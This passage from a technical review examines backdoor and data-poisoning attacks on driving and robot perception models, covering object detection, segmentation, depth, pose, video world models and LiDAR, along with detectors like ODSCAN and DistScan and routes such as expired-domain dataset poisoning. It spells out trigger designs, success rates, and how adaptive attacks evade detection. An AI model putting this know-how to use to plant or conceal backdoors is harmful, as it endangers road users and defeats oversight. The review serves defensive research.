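For global misclassification, the accuracy was 82.6%. Oddly, the accuracy and the two error rates in each row add up to 100%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, that can only be right if the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. The filter would then have missed 8% to 15% of the triggered images and rejected about 10% of the clean ones. Otherwise, the accuracy figures are too low.

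Detector Cleanse did much worse in a later test. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it against seven attacks and found an average ROC-AUC of about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also object that it relies on knowing what the attack does.

Their alternative, TRACE, needs only the detector's final output and some publicly available pictures. It makes two checks:

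- **Changing the background.** TRACE blends faint background scenes into the image. The confidence for a real object goes up and down, because detectors partly rely on the surroundings. The confidence for an object that a trigger has invented hardly changes.
- **Adding a familiar object.** TRACE pastes an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many places in the image. A clean image barely affects its detection. Near an erasing trigger the stop sign disappears too, and when it covers the trigger, the hidden objects come back.

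The first check has to exclude real stop signs and similar objects, because detectors recognise these confidently against any background. TRACE excludes them by comparing suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class.

TRACE's ROC-AUC, averaged over the seven attacks, was 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. It did worst, at 0.75 to 0.85, when the trigger combined two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 altered foregrounds, so the detector must run at least 80 times per image. At 25 frames a second, that would be at least 2,000 runs a second, which makes TRACE more suitable for checking stored or uploaded pictures than for use in a moving car.

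TRACE appears less resistant to attackers who know about it than Zhang and colleagues claim. In one of their tests, such an attacker reduced TRACE's ROC-AUC to 0.58, little better than guessing, while the success rate of the attacker's disappearance backdoor fell only from 89% to 75%.

### Scanning a detector before use

Scanners avoid the speed problem because they examine the model once. ODSCAN, from 2024, adapts trigger inversion to detectors. It first uses a few clean images to find the pairs of classes an attack is most likely to link, such as "person" and "car". It then searches for a patch that makes the detector mistake one for the other. Without the first step, it would have to search thousands of pairs. A scan takes a few minutes.

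ODSCAN and Django are scanners that reconstruct backdoor triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that ODSCAN correctly identified whether a model had a backdoor for 94% of 594 models from TrojAI, a US government programme to detect backdoors, compared with 61% for earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues write that both scanners need the model's weights and training data, although the TrojAI report mentions only a few clean images as the data ODSCAN uses.

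ODSCAN's search assumes that the trigger is a patch and that the attack links particular classes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on three attacks that affect the whole scene by relabelling every object, making every object vanish, or filling the image with false objects. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50%. The last two attacks have no pair of classes to find. ODSCAN also searches for single-colour patches, while some of the triggers had patterns such as a chessboard.

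Their own scanner, DistScan, checks the classes of the many rough predictions a detector makes before it discards duplicates and weak candidates. In a clean detector, these classes occur about as often as they did in the training data. Poisoning shifts the proportions even on images without a trigger, so DistScan doesn't need to look for one. If the attack makes the detector label objects as people, for example, it predicts people too often.

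DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of classes in the training data, Q is the distribution in the predictions and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where the sums run over all classes. The result is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose that 60% of the training objects are cars, 30% are people and 10% are bicycles. A clean detector whose predictions are 58% cars, 31% people and 11% bicycles has a divergence of 0.0002. For a backdoored one with 45%, 47% and 8%, it is 0.015, more than 60 times as large. DistScan flags a model if the divergence is above a threshold.

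DistScan's accuracy averaged 97% across 288 models. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on these same models, so a defender should expect somewhat lower accuracy on others. Each setting had only 18 clean models, so even with no false alarms among them, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

The 288 models include only backdoors that nearly destroyed the detector's performance when the trigger was present. In a further test, Wang and colleagues added three of the BadDet attacks, which affect single objects, and two other kinds of detector. The average ROC-AUC was 0.87 for DistScan and 0.58 for ODSCAN. ODSCAN was designed for attacks on single objects, so its success on the TrojAI models may depend on how closely those models' triggers match its assumptions.

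The table compares the four defences with published test results.

| Defence | Used | Access it needs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Once, before use | Weights, a few clean images | 94% accuracy on TrojAI models, 50% on scene-wide attacks |
| DistScan | Once, before use | Rough predictions, a few hundred clean images, class counts of the training data | 97% accuracy on scene-wide attacks, ROC-AUC of 0.87 on further tests |
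| Detector Cleanse | On every image | Class probabilities, patches from clean objects | 83–91% accuracy in its own test, ROC-AUC of about 0.65 in a later one |
| TRACE | On every image | Final output, public pictures | ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.91 |

DistScan uses class counts that usually come from the supplier, the party under suspicion. The defender would do better to get them from an independent source or count the objects in the data directly.

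### A class for every pixel

Some lane detectors use segmentation to find lane boundaries. Segmentation can also assign a class to every pixel of a scene, such as road, pavement, car or person, so that a car can identify the surfaces it can drive on. Earlier attacks on segmentation were mostly designed to make objects blend into the background. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, March 2026) extended this to six types of attack.

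The four types of attack differ in what the trigger changes. The table gives the range of success rates for three networks on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes.

| Attack | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object to object | A car becomes a person | 91–94% |
| Object to background | A car becomes road | 91–94% |
| Background to object | Road becomes a car | 96–98% |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | 91–93% |

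The other two types restrict what the backdoor changes or when it acts. An instance-level attack changes only the object that carries the trigger. Attacks on a single car had success rates of 89% and 91% and left the rest of the scene largely correct. A conditional attack works only when the trigger appears with a second feature, here a red car. It succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, and testers would be even less likely to activate such a backdoor by chance.

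The success rates appear to be percentages of pixels, not cars. A rate of 94% could therefore mean that 94 cars in 100 vanish, or that a thin outline of every car remains and the planning software might still react to it.

The attack worked much better on some objects than on others. The trigger made the model label 94% of cars as road, but only 75% of people, 41% of riders and motorcycles, and 1% of trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for trains to the small number of them in the data. The trigger worked best when it was on the object itself. When it was elsewhere in the image, the success rate for cars fell from 94% to 70%. With a single trigger, the model labelled only 49% of the pavement as road, but with five spread over the image, it labelled 93% as road.

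Zhang and colleagues write that these attacks largely preserve the quality of normal results. This holds for ConvNeXt-T, the most accurate of the three networks, which lost less than 0.01 in average overlap between predicted and true areas, the usual score. PSPNet's score fell from 0.59 to as low as 0.49, a drop that a buyer would probably notice if they had a clean version for comparison.

They also suggest that an attacker could print the trigger and put it up at the roadside. The triggers in these experiments were partly transparent shapes added to the images, and a printed sticker would look different.

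Newer designs were also vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 89% to 98% of the time against three networks based on transformers, the design behind language models. The Segment Anything Model outlines whatever object a user points to, without naming its class. Triggers made it distort, lose or invent outlines in about 91% of cases. That test used a different collection of images, so it isn't evidence about driving.

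### Defences tried on segmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences, three that repair or retrain the model and three that look for triggered images. Fine-tuning helped most, and the table shows the success rates after ten passes through clean images amounting to 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

| Attack | No defence | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | 94% | 93% | 61% | 49% |
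| Object to background | 94% | 91% | 62% | 53% |
| Background to object | 98% | 98% | 72% | 58% |
| Background to background | 93% | 92% | 68% | 56% |

The success rates were still falling when the test ended at 10%, so it's unclear how much clean data would remove the backdoor completely.

Pruning had almost no effect, but Zhang and colleagues removed only 10% of the channels in the last layer at most. In the fine-pruning study, Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% to 82% of a layer's neurons before the backdoors failed. Such heavy pruning might not be an option here, since lane detectors lost much of their accuracy after far less pruning.

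The third repair method, anti-backdoor learning, uses the loss during training to separate poisoned examples from clean ones and then retrains the model. The two groups had similar losses, and the new attacks still succeeded 78% to 91% of the time.

The three filters for triggered images, STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix, were mostly close to guessing, with ROC-AUC values of 0.43 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of STRIP suggests one reason. It computes the entropy of every pixel and combines the values into one score per image, so if the trigger affects a car that covers 5% of the picture, the other 95% dominates the score. Scoring each region separately, as Detector Cleanse does with boxes, might make the trigger easier to detect.

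## Attacks on depth, object pose and predicted video

Segmentation networks assign each pixel a class, while depth networks estimate its distance. Pose networks estimate an object's position and orientation, and video prediction networks predict what a driver will see next. An attack on any of these networks goes unnoticed only if the false output fits the rest of the scene.

### A car that vanishes from the depth map

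A monocular depth estimator turns one ordinary photograph into a depth map, which gives the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. A car could use it to judge how far ahead the next vehicle is. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first backdoors in such estimators.

They began with the BadNets method, adding a white patch to some training images and replacing each of those images' depth maps with the same fixed map. The network learned the backdoor but gave the same map for every triggered image. In a moving car, the depth map would stop changing as soon as the patch came into view, and comparing consecutive maps would reveal the fault.

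BadDepth changes only the part of the depth map that belongs to the car with the patch. A segmentation model finds the car's outline, and the attacker sets the depth inside it to zero. This can damage the map where the car overlaps other things, so a depth-completion model restores the area around the car by estimating missing distances from their surroundings. The rest of the map stays correct as the scene changes.

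The study doesn't explain how driving software would handle the zeros. In KITTI, the driving dataset that supplied the images, a zero marks a pixel without a measurement. Driving software might instead treat a zero as an object touching the camera and brake.

Guo and colleagues added a car to each KITTI picture, poisoned 10% of the training set and attacked four estimators. They measured the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, which is between 16 and 25 metres for a car 20 metres away. The table gives this share, in percent, for pixels on the car with the patch, so a low figure means the attack works. Each cell gives the result for a BadNets patch first and BadDepth second.

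| Estimator | Patch as trained | Patch moved | Snow | Average of eight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 37.8 / 27.4 | 67.0 / 25.5 | 88.4 / 34.2 | 62.1 / 28.6 |
| DCDepth | 35.2 / 32.9 | 61.8 / 39.4 | 83.2 / 38.9 | 56.3 / 37.4 |
| IEBins | 20.8 / 19.9 | 68.4 / 26.6 | 74.5 / 30.1 | 44.3 / 22.8 |
| NeWCRFs | 16.9 / 16.7 | 57.6 / 18.1 | 73.4 / 19.8 | 50.4 / 17.4 |

Both attacks used the same method to edit the depth maps, so the difference must come from the patch or the training images. For BadDepth, Guo and colleagues varied the patch's position, size, angle and colour, and added artificial fog, snow and frost. In a separate test on BTS, leaving out these variations raised the share of accurate pixels from 26.6% to 58.6% when the patch moved, but only from 30.1% to 34.5% in snow. The variations therefore explain much of BadDepth's advantage when the patch moves, but little of its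 advantage in snow.

Like the defended error in gaze estimation, this measure shows only that the distance was wrong, not whether the car seemed too near, seemed too far or disappeared.

On ordinary images, the backdoored estimators' share of accurate pixels fell by at most one percentage point, but their root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 37% to 60%. Guo and colleagues write that these estimators perform almost as well as clean ones, which is true only of the first measure. A buyer who had a clean estimator for comparison would probably notice the larger error.

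### The patch on a real car

Guo and colleagues also printed the patch and attached it to the back of a real car. They had no true distances, so they compared the estimates with and without the patch. These differed by 10.2 to 13.9, presumably in metres, depending on the estimator. With artificial weather added to the pictures, they differed by 6.6 to 12.6. In the published pictures, the car disappears from the depth map, while a BadNets patch has almost no effect.

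The study doesn't report how many photographs this test used, how far away the car was, or whether the estimated distance grew or shrank. The direction of the error matters because overestimating the distance could cause a collision, while underestimating it would cause needless braking. No vehicle acted on the false output, unlike in the trials with traffic cones.

Three general defences failed: five rounds of further training on clean data, pruning 10% of the network, and compressing the images to 60% of their original quality. Compression reduced normal performance more than it weakened the backdoor. The pruning test was mild, like the one on segmentation networks. Guo and colleagues didn't test a comparison with another sensor, such as radar, which would still detect the car in front. They acknowledge that the white patch is conspicuous.

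### A fixed error in an object's pose

A robot arm that picks up a box needs to know the box's pose, which is its position along three axes and its rotation about them. In *6DAttack*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into networks that estimate these six numbers. The trigger is another object in the scene, such as a banana or a Rubik's cube. The attacker adds a picture of this object to some training images and shifts their pose labels by a fixed offset.

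The study uses three measures of accuracy. The main one, ADD, places a digital model of the object in both the estimated and the true pose and averages the distance between matching points:

ADD = (1/m) Σ |(R̂x + t̂) − (Rx + t)|.

Here x runs over the m points of the digital model, R and t are the true rotation and position, and R̂ and t̂ are the estimates. A pose counts as correct if ADD is less than a tenth of the object's diameter, which is 2 centimetres for an object 20 centimetres across. The second measure requires a position error below 5 centimetres and a rotation error below 5°. The third requires an average error below 5 pixels when the points are projected onto the image.

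An attack counts as successful if the error in the estimated pose exceeds all of these limits. The success rate was 100% for every backdoored network, at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. But a random pose would also count as a success, so this figure shows that the trigger disrupts the network, not that the attacker can control the estimated pose.

Guo and colleagues therefore also measured how often the output matched the attacker's chosen pose. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 15%. DenseFusion and PoseDiffusion output the pose directly. PVNet first finds a few key points of the object in the image, and a geometric calculation then turns them into a pose.

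| Network, object and trigger | Correct on clean images by ADD, without → with backdoor | Matches attacker's pose by ADD | Matches within 5 cm and 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box, mouse | 100% → 99.9% | 97.7% | 53.7% |
| DenseFusion, pitcher, banana | 99.9% → 99.9% | 95.4% | 56.9% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple, Rubik's cube | 71.8% → 71.5% | 71.3% | 89.6% |
| PVNet, can, mouse | 54.4% → 18.0% | 15.5% | 46.4% |
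| PVNet, cat figure, mouse | 38.1% → 36.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| PVNet, cracker box, Rubik's cube | 53.9% → 46.6% | 34.3% | 31.8% |

When its backdoor was triggered, PoseDiffusion produced the attacker's pose about as often as it found the true pose on clean images. PVNet was much harder to control. The backdoor for the can object also reduced PVNet's clean accuracy by two thirds, a drop that ordinary testing would reveal.

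The study gives a success rate of exactly 0% for clean networks in every case. That is surprising, because the clean PVNet missed the 5-pixel limit in 16% of the cracker-box images even without a trigger. The zeros may not be measurements, in which case it's unclear how much the extra object disturbs a network without a backdoor.

The study tested only one defence, retraining on clean data. Retraining moved the outputs away from the attacker's exact pose but left the success rate unchanged, so the network was still wrong whenever the trigger was present. This may not help a robot arm much, since the arm would still miss the object. The experiments used image datasets, and no robot acted on the results.

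### When the errors agree but the outputs don't

The gaze backdoors made the model report one fixed direction for every face, which is why SecureGaze searches for similar outputs across faces. The false outputs in 6DAttack lack this similarity because they depend on the true pose.

Suppose a box is at −20, 0 and 30 centimetres along one axis in three pictures, and the backdoor adds 8 centimetres to each estimate. The outputs are −12, 8 and 38. The error is the same each time, but the outputs are as spread out as the true positions, so a search for agreeing outputs would not favour the trigger.

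A defender could therefore search for a small change to the images that shifts every output by the same amount. The search would also have to require a large shift, because leaving the images unchanged shifts every output by zero. For rotations, it would have to compare the turn from each old output to the new one instead of subtracting angles. This is an inference from how the attack works, and nobody has tested such a search on a pose estimator. It would probably work poorly for PVNet, whose false poses often missed the target.

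BadDepth falls between the two cases. The false depth maps differ because the streets differ, so a comparison of whole maps would miss the backdoor. But the attacker gave the pixels on the target car the same value in every poisoned map. A defender could outline the car in each test picture and look for a change that gives cars at 10, 20 and 40 metres the same depth, though this is also untested.

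| Attack | False output | What stays the same across scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze backdoors tested with SecureGaze | One direction for every face | The output |
| BadDepth | The true map with one car removed | The value on the target car |
| 6DAttack | The true pose plus an offset | The error |

### A rider who vanishes from the predicted future

Some experimental driving systems use a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a drive from the latest ones. A second network, the action module, plans the car's path from the world model's internal representation of the predicted frames. If the world model wrongly predicts an empty road, the action module may keep the car moving even though it has no backdoor of its own.

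In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a system of this kind, in which a world model called VaViM supplies the planner VaVAM. Each training clip had four frames for the model to observe and four for it to predict. In the poisoned clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the observed frames and left the later frames unchanged, so the model learned to predict that the rider would disappear.

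The labels in these clips are the frames to be predicted, which are genuine footage and so not false in the usual sense. An inspector who looked only at those frames would find nothing wrong, but someone who watched the whole clip could see the rider vanish between the fourth and fifth frames.

The test clips showed the rider in all four observed frames. Erasure meant that no rider was visible in any of the four predicted frames. A plan counted as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have slowed, stopped or given way.

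| Poisoned clips | Rider erased | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The false prediction changed the planned path. In the published example, the planner steers left around the rider when it uses the clean world model and goes straight when it uses the backdoored one. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the plan was unsafe in about 93% of cases where the rider had been erased. Shuai and colleagues had trained the planner only on correct paths, so the change must have come through the world model.

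The study doesn't state how many clips it tested, but nearly all the rates in the table are multiples of 1/80. If it tested 80 clips, the true erasure rate at 5% poisoning could be from about 84% to 97%. The backdoor was weaker when the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames: the erasure rate was 78.4%, and 64.8% of cases met both conditions.

These tests compare planned paths but don't have the car follow them, even in a simulator. A real system would plan again a moment later, with the rider closer. It might brake then, or the backdoor might erase the rider again. Shuai and colleagues didn't measure collisions or test any defences, and they tested only one system and one kind of trigger.

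The backdoor also reacts to things the attacker did not choose. A rider in blue disappeared in 34.2% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, compared with 18.8% for the yellow rider in the clean model. Shuai and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger. But if these rates are higher than a clean model's, the backdoor could also endanger ordinary cyclists, and road tests with many cyclists might expose it. The study does not give the clean-model rates for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle needed to measure this effect.

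Standard tests on clips without the trigger would not expose the attack, because the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both the quality of the predicted video and the accuracy of the planned path.

A defense that looks for matching outputs would probably fail here too, because each false prediction shows a different street, though all of them omit a road user. A defender could run an independent object detector on the last observed frame and the first predicted frame to check that nearby people don't disappear without a reason. Nobody has tested this check against BadDreamer.

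### Detection tests on poisoned world models

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) did test defences that look for agreement, though on simulated robot tasks instead of driving. The attacker trains and publishes a world model but has no access to the controller that someone later builds on it. The trigger moves the model's internal state to a point the attacker chose. The attacker has shaped the model's predictions around that point so that the controller's own calculations favour one particular action.

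In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the trigger reduced the success rate from 78% to 11%. It also reduced a simulated walking figure's score from 961 to 42. The same trigger left a clean model's walking score unchanged at 940, so the failure came from the backdoor.

A defence that looks for agreement should work well against these backdoors, because all triggered images lead to nearly the same internal state. Riaño and colleagues adapted STRIP, the filter that blends images. Comparing the controller's actions across the blends gave a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for a red patch, but only 0.72 for a faint change to the whole image. Comparing internal states instead raised the second figure to 1.00, but an attack designed to evade this check reduced it to 0.49, no better than guessing.

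Trigger inversion did worse unless the defender knew the attacker's chosen point. Without that knowledge, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for poisoned models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could reliably separate the two groups. Agreement can be a useful sign of a backdoor, but even a fixed internal target doesn't guarantee detection.

Repairing the models had much the same result as in 6DAttack. After further training on clean data, the arm closely followed the attacker's chosen action in 39% of triggered steps, down from 95%, but it completed only 8% of triggered tasks. Much stronger retraining removed the backdoor from the walking model but also cut its normal score by about a third.

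When a detector rejects an image, a moving machine still needs a safe action to take, because it can't stop and wait for the next one. A controller could also compare each prediction with the next real image, but by then it has already taken the first wrong action.

### LiDAR and three-dimensional boxes

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A three-dimensional detector turns these points into boxes with a position, size and heading, often after projecting the points onto an overhead map, called a bird's-eye view. LiDAR could reveal a car missing from a camera's depth map, but attackers can also poison the detectors that use LiDAR data.

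Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) report in *MOBA* that a 2022 attack used a large ball on a car's roof as its trigger. They wanted a less obvious trigger and chose titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters laser light well from many angles. They simulated its reflections in the training data and changed the labels. On LiDAR and camera data they collected outdoors, their attack made bounding boxes shrink or disappear 93.5% of the time.

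MOBA also worked on detectors that combine LiDAR with a camera. *BadFusion* (2024) describes an attack on such detectors that places the trigger only in the camera image. One backdoor can corrupt the combined result, so a network that merges two sensors does not provide two independent checks.

Both MOBA and the 2022 attack need false labels. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) avoid this by adding a dense cluster of points to cars that keep their correct labels. The detector learns to associate the cluster with cars, so it may mistake a pedestrian or cyclist with the same cluster for a car. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 training scenes, or 0.5%. The PointPillars detector then classified 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists with the cluster as cars, and missed nearly all the others.

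When a cluster of random points was also added to the training data, the detector labelled 42% of the people as cars and missed the other 58%. Most of the disruption therefore doesn't depend on the cluster's careful design. Parsons and Li don't compare these results with those of a clean detector, so the points themselves may be hiding some of the people. The cluster started as a ball with a radius of one metre, and the attack worked much less well when the radius was 90 centimetres or less. The tests were simulations, and it's unclear whether a person could carry a real object with the same effect.

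*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, reported that nobody had proposed a dedicated defence against backdoors in spatial perception. Its definition of spatial perception includes point-cloud classifiers, depth and pose estimation, and three-dimensional detection. The survey's claim is too broad, because Parsons and Li name two earlier defences for point-cloud classifiers, CloudFort and PointCRT.

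The finding still appears to hold for three-dimensional detectors. Parsons and Li explain that CloudFort expects one object and one decision per point cloud, while a detector must find many objects in a scene. They did not test any defence against Mirage. They considered searching the training data for compact, unusually bright clusters, but reflective traffic signs produce similar clusters throughout KITTI, so a simple brightness limit would cause too many false alarms.

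## How poisoned data or models could reach a production system

In most experiments so far, the attacker could already alter the training data or the model. In practice, an attacker would have to get that access through a public dataset, a firm that labels images, a base model that developers download, or the people who run the training.

### Public image collections

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, with a caption or label for each picture. The maintainers don't share the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so every user downloads them from the original websites. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired name can put a different picture at the listed address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and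 later users see different pictures.

The attacker needs some money but no contact with the maintainers. At 2023 prices, they could have spent $60 a year to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. The study also covers three older collections of face photographs.

| Collection | Images | On expired websites | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
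|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

For FaceScrub, 0.61% is about 600 images. The attacker can't change the labels, because they are part of the published list, but can choose addresses whose labels suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. By poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, they made a model misclassify a picture picked in advance as they intended 60% of the time. Because each attack targeted a single picture, the result doesn't show that 1,000 images are enough for a backdoor that works on any picture.

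The researchers also bought a few expired domain names from each collection, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two collections for websites whose owner and images had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

Maintainers can guard against this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash for every picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Users can then discard pictures that don't match their hashes. Six of the collections in the study have since added hashes, and the most popular download program can now check them. But three collections released after the researchers' warning have none. FaceScrub and PubFig do have hashes, but almost none of the scripts people use to download them check the hashes.

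Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. The CC3M dataset, from 2018, contains 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who enforced the check would lose more than 60% of the available images.

Developers still share datasets as links. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion links, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers reissued it in August 2024 without the links to that material. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), DataComp CommonPool, intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B, also consists of links.

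Gaze datasets with measured labels are harder to reach this way, because they consist of purpose-made recordings. Public pictures can still be used at an earlier stage of training, as in Li and Soleymani's work. An attacker who altered some of those pictures wouldn't control their labels, which come from other models. The attacker would probably need a clean-label attack, a type that worked poorly on gaze in Vidican's tests.

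### Paid annotation

To train lane and object detectors, people must draw lines and boxes on huge numbers of images, and developers often pay outside firms to do it. An annotator controls the labels but usually not the images, so a backdoor would have to use an object that already appears in some of the images as its trigger. If the firm also returned altered images, the customer could find them by comparing their hashes with those of the originals.

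There is some evidence that annotators sabotage data. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, one of whom described a partner company's labelling staff who felt threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Such sabotage makes a model worse in general, which ordinary testing should reveal. Planting a backdoor would take more knowledge and care.

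The usual check is a label audit, in which a second person relabels a random sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong and the auditor recognises every error, the chance of seeing none of them in n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a fraction p of the images are poisoned, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3/p images to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. That is about 300 images for a poisoning rate of 1%, and 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Having two unconnected firms label every image would catch rarer errors but double the labeling cost.

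An auditor should check gaze labels by recomputing them from the recorded positions of the camera, the head and the point the person was looking at, because looking at the image isn't enough to find small errors.

### Downloaded base models

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, in which 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Only about 9% of the respondents' companies were carmakers or their suppliers, so these shares may differ in the car industry.

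In the BadNets study, retraining a traffic-sign model on Swedish signs weakened its backdoor but didn't remove it. An attacker also can't easily make a backdoor produce a label that the base model doesn't have yet. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor that overcomes both obstacles.

The attack exploits the way developers adapt a base model. They copy its layers, freeze the early ones, replace the last one and train only the unfrozen layers on their own data. The frozen layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the retrained layers learn which features belong to which label.

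The attacker trains the base model so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same features as pictures of a chosen target, such as a particular person. The base model has no label for that person, so it never outputs their name. Later, a company adapts the model to recognise its staff, who include this person. The company's training is not tampered with, but it links those features to the person's name. This activates the backdoor, and the adapted model tends to identify pictures with the trigger as that person.

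Let F be the computation in the frozen layers, x′ any picture with the trigger and xₜ a picture of the target. The attacker makes F(x′) ≈ F(xₜ). If g is whatever the company's retrained layers compute, then

g(F(x′)) ≈ g(F(xₜ)).

The company can train g in any way it likes, and the model will still confuse the two as long as F stays frozen.

The table gives results for four tasks. In the second column, the attacker had between 3 and 50 pictures of the target, and in the third, the attacker had one.

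| Task | Success, several pictures | Success, one picture | Accuracy with clean → backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% → 97.3% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% → 85.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% → 91.8% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% → 90.8% |

Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, but the face recogniser's accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. A company that also tried another base model might notice the difference.

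In the traffic-sign test, the base model recognised German signs and the adapted model recognised US signs. The attack also had a 100% success rate when the researchers prepared it with their own phone pictures of stop signs. The trigger was still a digital square covering 4% of the image, so although they call this a real-world attack, it is unclear whether a printed sticker would work.

Most defences failed in tests on the face recogniser. Neural Cleanse has no target label to examine in the base model, and in the adapted model it found a patch that looked quite different from the real trigger. Fine-pruning began to weaken the attack once it had removed a quarter of the neurons, but it eventually reduced accuracy to below 11.5%. Blurring the pictures enough to bring the attack's success rate below 20% reduced accuracy to below 65%.

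Retraining more layers did stop the attack. The face recogniser had 16 layers, with the backdoor in the 14th, and the attack's success rate fell to zero once the retraining included an earlier layer. But accuracy falls if a company retrains many layers with few pictures. Companies should also be wary of a supplier's advice on which layers to freeze, because a dishonest supplier would recommend freezing those with the backdoor.

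Retraining isn't a guarantee against other backdoors, as Chan and colleagues' tests with object detectors showed.

Yao and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to gaze estimation. If a trigger produces the features of a face looking at the camera, a gaze estimator built on the frozen layers should output that direction. But a network trained for another task may not keep enough detail around the eyes for accurate gaze estimation. Developers would then have to retrain the early layers, which would probably remove the backdoor.

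More recent warnings about this route concern language models. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and saved models could make AI coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Insiders and outsourced training

Whoever runs the training controls the pictures, the labels, the settings and the final weights, so they could poison a model without exploiting any of the weaknesses described above. There is little evidence that this happens. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the only other report of poisoning mentioned systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", with no further detail. In their 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties had no access to their training data, but this doesn't rule out tampering by the respondents' own staff.

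A company could have a separate team repeat the training from the recorded data and code, then compare the two models' outputs on many pictures, including some of people with unusual glasses, hats and stickers. The weights won't match, because training normally starts from random values. The comparison could reveal tampering with the training or the finished weights if one of the pictures set off the backdoor. It wouldn't reveal poisoned data, because both models would have learned from it.

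Buyers of finished models are in a weaker position. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that organisations can often see little or none of the data behind the models they acquire, and that it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside data and models. Vehicle cybersecurity rules already require a carmaker to manage risks from suppliers, and it can ask for access to the data in its contract. Without that access, it can only scan the finished model.

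### Reported incidents

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a review led by the European Commission's research centre, found no known poisoning incident involving an autonomous vehicle. The review grades attacks by how close they have come to real traffic. Level I covers attacks tested on a suitable algorithm but an unrelated task, and level II covers those tested on a driving task. Level III requires a test on a vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV requires a test on a car on the road. Of the selected poisoning attacks in the review's table, only one, an attack on lane detection using traffic cones, reaches level III, and none reaches level IV.

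*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with AI agents, finds an extensive academic literature on AI security but relatively few documented incidents in practice. Kovacs (2026), in *First Malware Built Specifically for Car Head Units Fuels Botnet*, reports on an attack on the computers behind cars' central displays, but it used conventional malware and did not involve training data.

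The clearest public attempt to taint image data was a protest by artists. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they uploaded pictures saying "NoAI" to the website ArtStation to spoil future training data. They did this openly and weren't trying to install a backdoor.

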